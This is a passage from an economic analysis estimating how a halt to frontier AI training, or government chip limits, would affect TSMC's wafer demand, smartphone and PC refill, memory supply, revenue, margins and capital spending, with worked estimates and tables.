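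Phones under $200 typically use processors made on older 12- or 6-nanometre processes, because a leading-edge chip would take too much of the budget. The N3 phone chips that Chiam and colleagues list are for expensive models: Apple's A17 to A19, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and MediaTek's Dimensity series. If sales of cheap phones recovered, they would mostly fill older production lines.

C.C. Wei made a similar point in January when an analyst asked about memory prices. He said TSMC supplied chips for most high-end smartphones, whose buyers were less sensitive to those prices. Asked about the effect in 2027, he answered, "For TSMC, no impact."

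TSMC has since become more cautious. In April, Wei said the company was "very mindful" of rising component prices, and in July that consumer and price-sensitive markets were "being challenged". In October, according to 张, he said these markets were still suffering and that TSMC was planning prudently for 2027. The 10% rise in smartphone revenue between the second and third quarters supports his January view so far. But if expensive memory hardly reduced sales of high-end phones, cheaper memory would probably not increase them much.

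### How many phones it takes to fill the N3 lines

A typical high-end phone processor has an area of about 105 square millimetres. A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a 300-millimetre wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150²) ÷ S − (π × 300) ÷ √(2S)

*S* is the area of the die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, which gives 673. The second subtracts 65 for the incomplete dies around the edge. That leaves about 608 dies per wafer before defects, so 100,000 wafers can supply processors for about 60 million phones.

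Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that smartphones would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, enough for about 260 million processors. They calculated that shifting 5% of those wafers to accelerators would let TSMC make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. Shifting 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

If a halt led customers to cancel 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, it would free up about 109,000 TSMC wafers, enough for 66 million phone processors. To replace the lost demand for wafers, phone makers would have to sell 94 more phones for each cancelled Rubin, or 44 for each cancelled TPU.

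These ratios may be too high. They imply only about six Rubin GPUs per wafer, whereas a GPU made from two dies as large as the H100's would fit about 30 times on a wafer before defects. The estimate may include other N3 chips in the Rubin system, or allow for a high defect rate early in production. We can avoid this problem by starting from AI's total use of N3 wafers:

1. Zeng gives TSMC's capacity target for N3 as 165,000 wafers a month, or 1.98 million a year.
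2. AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, so it would use about 1.2 million of those wafers.
3. A broad halt that removed 37% of AI orders would free about 440,000 wafers a year.
4. If inference replaced 60% of the lost orders, about 176,000 wafers would still need another buyer.

| N3 wafers | Wafers per year | Phones they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of smartphone wafers | 22,000 | 13 million |
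| 25% of smartphone wafers | 109,000 | 66 million |
| Freed by a broad halt, after inference refill | 176,000 | 106 million |
| All smartphone wafers, 2026 | 437,000 | 262 million |
| Freed by a broad halt, before any refill | 440,000 | 264 million |
| All AI wafers, 2026 | 1.2 million | 713 million |

A broad halt would therefore free about as many N3 wafers as all smartphones were expected to use in 2026. If inference used none of these wafers, phone makers would have to double their sales of phones with N3 chips to use them all. Even with inference using its share, they would need to sell 106 million more of these phones, over 40% of a year's iPhone sales.

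These figures are somewhat high because 165,000 wafers a month is a target, and TSMC's average output for the year was probably lower. If output averaged 140,000, a broad halt would free about 370,000 wafers a year, still far more than phone makers could use.

### Could cheaper memory revive sales?

Freed-up wafers alone would do little for phone makers, whose main problem is the price of memory. A halt would also ease that problem, because each cancelled accelerator reduces demand for high-bandwidth memory.

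Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, nearly 80% of the demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2026. This implies that consumer devices need about 111 billion gigabits a year and accelerators about 35 billion. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so a manufacturer could make about three more gigabits of ordinary DRAM for each gigabit of high-bandwidth memory it stopped making.

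If inference replaced some of the lost orders, a broad halt would reduce accelerator orders by about 15%. The capacity used to make 5.2 billion gigabits of high-bandwidth memory could then make about 15.5 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM instead. That would allow consumer devices to have 14% more memory than planned, or 35% more if inference replaced none of the lost orders. The halt would also free the ordinary memory used in AI servers. Each of Nvidia's Vera host processors comes with 1,536 gigabytes, the same amount as 128 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

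Phone makers might not get all of this memory. Server owners want more of it too, and IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and server customers first. AI customers' long-term contracts could also delay the shift from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary DRAM. But memory makers would have little reason to resist that shift, because in March ordinary DRAM was already about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, or more so.

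Forecasts for 2028 suggest that sales would recover only slowly. IDC expects some relief in the second half of that year as memory makers add capacity. It forecasts that PC shipments will then rise 4.0% and smartphone shipments 3.1%, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Counterpoint Research predicts a larger rebound for phones, of 6%, but that would still leave shipments 14% below their 2025 level, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

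The recovery is weak partly because manufacturers are dropping cheap models to concentrate on more profitable ones. IDC expects smartphone revenue to rise by 1.9% in 2027, to $650 billion, even as shipments fall. Companies that can earn more from fewer phones may not rush to bring back their cheapest ones. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical" because they expected memory to stay more expensive than before. IDC also expected PC prices to stay above 2025 levels and long-term PC demand to weaken, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*.

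Most of these forecasts assume that AI companies will keep buying memory. A sudden halt could lower memory prices sooner and further than new factories would. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that analysts think PC sales would not rebound even if demand for AI fell.

In February, IDC expected phone sales to grow by 2% in 2027, and it now expects them to fall by 12.6%. Its forecast of the recovery could be just as wrong. A stronger recovery than forecast would help TSMC's leading edge only if people bought expensive devices, and sales of those have fallen least.

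### Moving designs and tools between nodes

Makers of cheaper phones could eventually use the freed-up N3 wafers, but not in the first year. Each node has its own transistors and layout rules, so engineers moving a 6-nanometre design to N3 have to redo much of the circuit layout, make test chips and check that the new version works.

Wei said in January that it takes two to three years to learn to use an advanced technology fully and prepare a product for it, and another one to two years to reach high-volume production. In July he put the whole process, including preparing the capacity, at about five years. He was explaining why TSMC's customers could not quickly switch to a competitor. A company that already designs N3 chips could move another product to N3 faster, but a halt would still have to last for years before new designs filled many wafers.

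Phone makers could respond faster by using existing N3 chips in more phones, for example by putting last year's flagship processor in a mid-range model. Epoch AI gives $20,000 as a typical price for an N3 wafer, so each die costs about $33 before defects, packaging and the designer's profit. That is affordable in a $500 phone but probably not in a $150 one.

The low cost per die also means TSMC couldn't do much to revive phone sales by cutting its prices. A 20% discount on N3 wafers would save about $7 per phone. IDC's figures imply that the average phone cost about $585 in 2026, and higher memory prices had raised that average by far more than $7.

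TSMC can also shift capacity among N7, N5 and N3, though it has not said which machines it converts. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC also moves some steps of N3 production to other factories. After a halt, TSMC could stop converting N5 tools to N3 and might use some N3 equipment to make N5 or N7 wafers. This would help if customers wanted more mid-range chips, but N5 and N7 wafers sell for less than N3 wafers.

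N2 is not part of this sharing arrangement. It uses a new kind of transistor, called a nanosheet, and TSMC makes it in new factories in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. 张 reports that TSMC expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. New phone processors are moving to N2, while most of the wafers a halt would free are N3. A phone maker that has designed its next processor for N2 can't switch back to N3 just because N3 wafers have become easier to get.

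Some customers may have moved off N3 only because they could not get enough wafers. If TSMC makes 165,000 N3 wafers a month and AI's share of them rises in 2027 as much as Chiam and colleagues expect, phones, PCs and other products would get about 500,000 fewer. If a tenth of that drop came from customers who still wanted N3, they would take back about 50,000 wafers. However, customers who chose N3 over N2 would free up N2 wafers, so TSMC's total sales would rise only if someone else bought those.

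PCs might bring TSMC less business than their shipments suggest. Apple's Mac processors use N3, as do Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake chips. But Intel makes its newer Panther Lake processor with its own 18A process, and Zeng says volume shipments began in late 2025. Intel's factories would therefore get some of the benefit if laptop sales recovered.

### What the replacement orders would be worth

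A phone wafer brings TSMC about half as much revenue as an AI wafer when packaging is included. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates imply that the four largest accelerator designers paid about $17,500 per wafer for processors and about $21,000 more for CoWoS packaging. Phone processors don't use CoWoS, so an N3 phone wafer would bring in about $20,000, plus a smaller amount if TSMC also did the simpler packaging.

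| Buyer | Wafer | CoWoS packaging per processor wafer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, 2025 average | $17,500 | $21,000 | $38,500 |
| High-end phones, N3 | $20,000 | None | $20,000 |
| Phones, N5 | $17,500 | None | $17,500 |

The real difference could be larger, since Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC gets higher average prices for AI designs. TSMC's revenue from N3 wafers was about $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it met its target of 165,000 wafers a month, it received about $27,000 for each, well above Epoch AI's figure. This may be because TSMC made more wafers than its target or because prices rose. If AI customers pay more than phone makers for the same node, a phone wafer would replace less than half of the lost revenue.

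The table gives estimates of how much of the loss different recoveries in phones and PCs would replace. We assume that a PC processor takes twice as much silicon as a phone processor, so about 290 PC processors fit on a wafer.

| Recovery in device sales | N3 wafers needed | Share of 440,000 freed wafers | Share of lost AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones regain the 10 million sales lost by 2027 | 17,000 | 4% | 2% |
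| IDC's 2028 recovery, with every extra device on N3 | 80,000 | 18% | 9% |
| 14% more devices, with a quarter of the phones and half of the PCs on N3 | 110,000 | 25% | 13% |

The middle case is generous because it puts every additional device on N3, even cheap ones. The last case assumes that all the memory freed by the halt goes into consumer devices and that people buy them.

A second estimate, based on TSMC's smartphone revenue, covers every node. If smartphones account for 21% of revenue again in the fourth quarter, they will bring in about $39 billion in 2026. IDC's 3.1% recovery would add $1.2 billion, or 7% of the roughly $16 billion that TSMC would lose from accelerators before any refill. Counterpoint's 6% would add $2.4 billion, or 14%. But cheap phones would probably account for much of either recovery, and TSMC earns less from their processors. Allowing for this, and for some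 customers' unmet demand for N3 wafers, a refill of 5% to 10% seems most likely.

A halt with chip limits would give phones and PCs a much larger role, because inference might no longer be able to use the freed wafers. But they still couldn't replace all the lost orders. If TSMC lost all its AI orders for N3, including those for host processors and networking chips, that would free enough wafers for about 713 million phones, or three-quarters of the phones IDC expects to ship in 2027.

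The effect on memory would also be far greater. If manufacturers stopped making high-bandwidth memory altogether, they could nearly double the supply of DRAM for consumer devices. Memory prices would probably fall sharply, and even phones under $100 might become profitable again. TSMC would gain orders for older nodes, but it would still need other orders to fill most of its N3 lines.

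## Revenue and profit under three kinds of halt

A broad halt to frontier training would probably cost TSMC about $6 billion in its first year, or 3% of its 2026 revenue, if other customers took as much of the freed capacity as they could. If nobody took it, the loss would be about $16 billion, or 9%. A narrow halt would probably cost almost nothing, while a ban on new accelerators could remove about a quarter of revenue. Profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue, because most of a chip factory's costs continue when its machines are idle.

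### Multiplying the factors

The table applies the revenue formula to 2026 sales of $176 billion, assuming AI chips account for 20%, 25% or 30% of those sales. The fraction of AI orders lost is calculated from the halted share of computing and the planned growth in the stock of chips.

The share of lost orders that TSMC could replace depends on the kind of halt. For a broad halt, the middle case assumes that orders for inference replace 60% and orders for phones and PCs another 5%. The low-loss case assumes that all lost orders are replaced, and the high-loss case assumes only 25% are. After a narrow halt, customers already waiting for wafers would probably take all the freed capacity, so the low-loss and middle cases assume full replacement, while the high-loss case assumes half.

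The table also includes a halving of accelerator orders, which any of the halts could cause if buyers lost confidence in AI's growth. Demand for inference can't replace the lost orders, because the companies that buy chips for inference are the ones cutting back. That leaves phone and PC chips, which would replace 5% to 10% of the lost orders.

| Case | AI-chip share | AI orders lost | Loss before refill | Refill | Revenue at risk |
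|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow halt, low | 20% | 3% | 0.6% ($1.1bn) | 100% | None |
| Narrow halt, middle | 25% | 5% | 1.3% ($2.2bn) | 100% | None |
| Narrow halt, high | 30% | 8% | 2.4% ($4.2bn) | 50% | 1.2% ($2.1bn) |
| Broad halt, low | 20% | 29% | 5.8% ($10.2bn) | 100% | None |
| Broad halt, middle | 25% | 37% | 9.3% ($16.3bn) | 65% | 3.2% ($5.7bn) |
| Broad halt, high | 30% | 44% | 13.2% ($23.2bn) | 25% | 9.9% ($17.4bn) |
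| Orders halved, low | 20% | 50% | 10.0% ($17.6bn) | 10% | 9.0% ($15.8bn) |
| Orders halved, middle | 25% | 50% | 12.5% ($22.0bn) | 7.5% | 11.6% ($20.4bn) |
| Orders halved, high | 30% | 50% | 15.0% ($26.4bn) | 5% | 14.3% ($25.1bn) |

The low and high rows are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction.

These losses are relative to what TSMC would otherwise have sold, so its revenue could still grow. If the middle broad halt had applied to all of 2026 with no refill, TSMC would have sold about $160 billion, 31% more than in 2025.

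In the middle broad halt, orders would fall by half if buyers expected the permitted work to grow slightly less, 2.24-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

After the first year, once owners had put the released chips to use, the loss before refill would shrink to 22% of AI orders, or 5.5% of revenue ($9.7 billion at the 2026 level). But refill would probably weaken too.

A later halt would affect a larger share of TSMC's business. If the company's January growth forecasts for AI accelerators and total revenue both came true, accelerators would bring in nearly half of its revenue in 2029. Losing 37% of those orders would then cost TSMC about 18% of its revenue, twice the share in 2026, before it filled the freed capacity with other orders.

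### Packaging and other data-centre chips

If accelerator revenue already includes packaging, adding the losses from idle packaging lines to these losses would count them twice. It probably does include packaging, because TSMC's accelerator revenue in 2025 was about three times what the four largest designers spent on processor wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate. Smaller designers and higher prices are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

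A broad halt could idle capacity for about 34,000 CoWoS wafers a month, worth $6.9 billion a year, if inference demand did not refill it. The $16.3 billion already includes this sum, assuming accelerator revenue includes packaging. If accelerator revenue excluded packaging, AI's share of sales would be about seven percentage points higher, and the middle loss before refill would rise to nearly 12% of revenue.

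The table leaves out host processors and network chips. If a fifth of TSMC's $72 billion in other HPC revenue depends on AI data centres, and those orders also fell by 37%, TSMC would lose another $5.3 billion before refill, or $1.9 billion after the same 65% refill. The loss could be smaller because AI agents, which need many CPUs, could keep running.

### Which input matters most

Refill matters most because it is so uncertain. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the middle case of the broad halt.

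| Input | Range | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refill | 100% to 25% | $0 to $12.2bn |
| AI-chip share of revenue | 20% to 30% | $4.6bn to $6.8bn |
| Research share of frontier developers' computing | 40% to 60% | $4.6bn to $6.7bn |
| Planned growth in the stock of chips | Threefold to twofold | $5.1bn to $6.8bn |
| TSMC's annual revenue | $176bn to $213bn | $5.7bn to $6.9bn |

A one-point change in the AI-chip share would change the loss by $230 million, compared with $160 million for a one-point change in refill. But we know the AI-chip share to within about ten points, while plausible values for refill span 75 points.

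Most of the uncertainty about refill comes from how fast the frontier developers' inference would grow in the year after a halt. If it grew 2.5-fold, as already planned, TSMC would lose $15.5 billion. The loss would be $12.2 billion with threefold growth and $5.7 billion, the middle estimate, with fourfold growth. With fivefold growth, there would be no loss.

Better figures for AI's share of revenue would therefore improve the estimate only slightly. It would help much more to know how many customers AI developers were turning away just before the halt, and whether use of existing models kept growing between releases.

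### When governments also limit chips

Chip limits could stop inference buyers from taking the freed capacity, and could also remove orders that a broad halt would leave alone. The loss would depend on the rule:

- A mild rule would let buyers purchase the inference chips they had already planned, but no more. TSMC would lose the research orders, and only phones and PCs could replace them.
- A stricter rule could freeze the computing sold each year at the previous year's level. If the stock had been due to grow 2.5-fold for a second year, this would remove 60% of planned orders.
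- An outright ban on new accelerators would remove them all.

| Rule | AI-chip share | AI orders lost | Loss before refill | Refill | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra inference chips (low) | 20% | 29% | 5.8% ($10.2bn) | 10% | 5.2% ($9.2bn) |
| Annual sales frozen (middle) | 25% | 60% | 15.0% ($26.4bn) | 7.5% | 13.9% ($24.4bn) |
| No new accelerators (high) | 30% | 100% | 30.0% ($52.8bn) | 5% | 28.5% ($50.2bn) |

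If AI chips are a quarter of revenue instead of 30%, an outright ban would cost about $41 billion after refill. Phones might replace more of the lost revenue than the table assumes, because a ban would make memory much cheaper. A one-fifth rise in TSMC's smartphone revenue would add nearly $8 billion. But a ban would also end most demand for AI host processors and network chips, and each tenth of other HPC revenue lost this way would cost TSMC another $7 billion.

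The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be less severe than a ban, because buyers could still get inference chips with approval. If inspectors approved purchases quickly, TSMC's loss could be close to that of an ordinary broad halt. If approvals took months, TSMC would lose many of the inference orders that would otherwise replace training orders in the first year, when it would need them most.

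### From lost sales to lost profit

A foundry's fixed costs stay the same however many wafers it makes, and the largest is depreciation. TSMC spreads the price of a machine over the years it expects to use it, about five for most equipment, and records part of the cost each quarter even if the machine is idle.

Profit therefore depends heavily on utilisation, the share of factory capacity in use. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reports that utilisation reached 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026, about four percentage points more than analysts had expected. At that level, TSMC spreads its fixed costs over almost as many wafers as it can make. After a halt, N3 and CoWoS lines would be idle the most, and TSMC would have to spread the cost of the idle machines over the wafers it still made.

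TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) give enough detail to split the cost of making its products:

| Second quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share of production cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | NT$184bn | 45% | 14% |
| Staff | NT$77bn | 19% | 6% |
| Everything else | NT$149bn | 36% | 12% |
| Total | NT$410bn | 100% | 32% |

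"Everything else" includes materials, chemicals and electricity. As a simple model, assume that this part falls in line with revenue and that depreciation and staff costs do not change. If the same split held in the third quarter, a broad halt with no refill would work out as follows:

1. TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin of 66.4%. Production cost $15.7 billion, which left a gross profit of $31.0 billion.
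2. About $10.0 billion of the cost was fixed, and $5.7 billion varied with sales.
3. A 9.3% fall in revenue removes $4.3 billion of sales but saves only $0.5 billion of cost.
4. Revenue falls to $42.4 billion and gross profit to $27.2 billion. The gross margin is now 64.2%.

Gross profit falls by 12%. Operating profit, which also subtracts research and administrative expenses, falls by 14% if TSMC does not cut those expenses. Each dollar of lost sales reduces gross profit by 88 cents, more than the 66 cents that an average dollar of sales contributes.

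| Case | Revenue lost | Gross margin | Fall in operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, actual | – | 66.4% | – |
| Broad halt, middle, after refill | 3.2% | 65.7% | 5% |
| Broad halt, middle, before refill | 9.3% | 64.2% | 14% |
| Orders halved, middle, after refill | 11.6% | 63.6% | 17% |
| Annual chip sales frozen, after refill | 13.9% | 63.0% | 21% |
| No new accelerators, high, after refill | 28.5% | 57.9% | 43% |

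The middle broad halt would reduce TSMC's gross margin by less than one percentage point after refill. TSMC expected the start of N2 production to reduce the margin by three to four points in the second half of 2026. Even the outright ban would leave the margin above 56%, the minimum that TSMC considers achievable over the long term, in good years and bad.

TSMC's staff costs are partly variable, because profit-sharing bonuses, which made up 28% of them in the second quarter, would shrink with profit. If all staff costs fell in line with sales, each dollar of lost sales would reduce gross profit by about 81 cents instead of 88. Refilling AI capacity with phone orders could have the opposite effect, because TSMC would have to make more wafers to earn the same revenue, which would raise its variable costs.

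### What happened when sales fell in 2023

The simple model greatly underestimates the fall in TSMC's gross margin during its last downturn. Between 2022 and 2023, revenue fell by 4.5% in Taiwan dollars, and the gross margin fell by 5.2 points, from 59.6% to 54.4%. With the 2026 cost split, the model predicts a fall of only 1.2 points, to 58.4%.

The third quarter of 2023 was similar. According to TSMC (2023), revenue was 10.8% lower than a year earlier and net income was 24.9% lower. These figures imply that net income fell by about NT$70 billion, slightly more than the roughly NT$66 billion fall in revenue. Fixed costs alone can't explain that, so costs must have risen or other income must have fallen.

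For the whole of 2023, TSMC's production costs rose by about 8% while sales fell. Costs rose partly because TSMC was starting N3 production and had to begin depreciating the new equipment. A halt in 2027 could come at a similarly bad time, because TSMC's depreciation rose by a fifth between the first and second quarters of 2026 and more N2 and N3 capacity is due in 2027. If production costs rose by 8% during the broad halt in the worked example, the gross margin would fall to about 60% and operating profit would fall by 20%.

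The model fits years of growth better. According to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, revenue rose by 32% that year and production costs by 20%, so each extra dollar of sales added about 72 cents of gross profit. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose by 36% and costs by 6%, so each extra dollar added 93 cents. The model's 88 cents is between these two figures, but prices, exchange rates and the mix of products also changed in both periods.

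So the margins in the table are probably too high for a halt that begins while TSMC is opening new factories. The size of the overestimate depends on how quickly TSMC could stop expanding.

### What TSMC could postpone

TSMC could postpone little of its 2026 capital spending but much of what it plans for later years. In July it raised the 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it kept that range, Focus Taiwan reports. By the end of September it had spent about $41 billion, leaving $19–23 billion for the fourth quarter. Much of that must be for machines and buildings that suppliers are already delivering. In June TSMC owed contractors and equipment makers NT$291 billion, or about $9 billion.

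About 70% to 80% of the budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, is for advanced manufacturing processes, and 10% to 20% is for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. A halt would hurt both groups. Another 10% of the budget is for specialty processes.

C.C. Wei said in October that nearly 20 factories were under construction, according to the transcript published by 张. TSMC plans to build 13 factories for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. Their schedules show which ones a halt in early 2027 could still affect:

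| Factory | Planned volume production | Room to postpone |
|---|---|---|
| New N3 factory in Tainan | First half of 2027 | Very little |
| Second Arizona factory (N3) | Third quarter of 2027 | Some, because TSMC is still installing machines |
| Another N3 factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 | A lot |
| Second factory in Japan (N3) | 2028 | A lot, subject to subsidy terms |
| Further Arizona factories, from an extra $100bn | No firm date | Nearly all |

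The last column is a judgement based on how close each factory is to production. All of the factories with dates are for N3, the node that most AI accelerators will use in 2027.

The extra Arizona investment, which TSMC announced in July, would be the easiest to delay. It brings the planned total there to $265 billion and would pay for at least four more factories. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said it depended on the market and customer demand. TSMC is also considering Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. TSMC could drop either idea at little cost.

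TSMC can also finish a building and leave it empty. Machines account for most of the cost of a modern chip factory, and depreciation on them starts only when they are ready for use, so delaying their installation would save cash immediately and protect the margin later.

TSMC would have to postpone about $25 billion of equipment purchases, though, to offset the loss from the middle broad halt. That halt would reduce gross profit by about $5 billion a year after refill, and $25 billion of machines, spread over five years, adds the same amount to annual depreciation. If TSMC instead completed a full year of spending at $62 billion and earned nothing from it, depreciation could rise by as much as $12 billion a year, or 7% of 2026 revenue. The real increase would be smaller, because buildings last longer than machines and older machines would reach the end of their depreciation. But continuing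 to expand after a halt could still reduce profit more than the lost orders did.

TSMC has cut spending before. It planned to spend $40 billion to $44 billion in 2022, then reduced the plan to about $36 billion that October. Spending fell to roughly $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Wei seems well aware of the danger of building too much, and said in January that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

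Several things would make TSMC reluctant to cut investment deeply. Its grant agreements with governments in the United States, Germany, Japan and China include construction timelines. A delay in Arizona would also postpone the tax credit it can claim there, which is worth 35% of qualifying investment. Equipment is in short supply, and a competitor might take a delivery slot that TSMC gave up. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so if TSMC stopped work during a one-year pause, it could be short of capacity when orders returned.

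TSMC could afford to keep building if its operating profit fell by 20%. In the third quarter it generated about NT$920 billion of cash from operations and spent NT$443 billion on capital projects, and it held $126 billion in cash and securities. Whether it continued construction would depend mainly on how long it expected the halt to last.

Customers have also paid in advance to reserve some of the capacity. TSMC held NT$234 billion (about $7 billion) of these payments in June, up from NT$190 billion in December. The part classed as long-term more than doubled, which suggests that customers were reserving capacity further ahead. The accounts do not show how much came from AI companies. TSMC either refunds the money or deducts it from later bills, as agreed with each customer, so the payments would not necessarily cover the cost of idle factories.

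### Outside forecasts

There appears to be no widely cited estimate of what a halt to AI training would cost TSMC. Analysts mostly forecast how fast the company will grow. In July, the consensus that Qasim and Tyagi describe put 2026 revenue at $171.6 billion, about $4 billion less than TSMC now expects. They report that analysts expected most of the growth to come from higher volumes and fuller factories, and less from higher prices. A halt would undermine both sources of growth. Their summary includes no forecast for a slowdown, so we can't compare it directly with the losses estimated here.

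Analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to grow. 张 reports that their average forecast for 2027 was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. TSMC said it was too early to give a figure. Since new factories take years to build, spending that much makes sense only if demand stays strong until at least 2029. If a halt led TSMC to hold 2027 spending at about $62 billion, it would spend $13 billion to $28 billion less than these forecasts, and its equipment suppliers would lose those sales.
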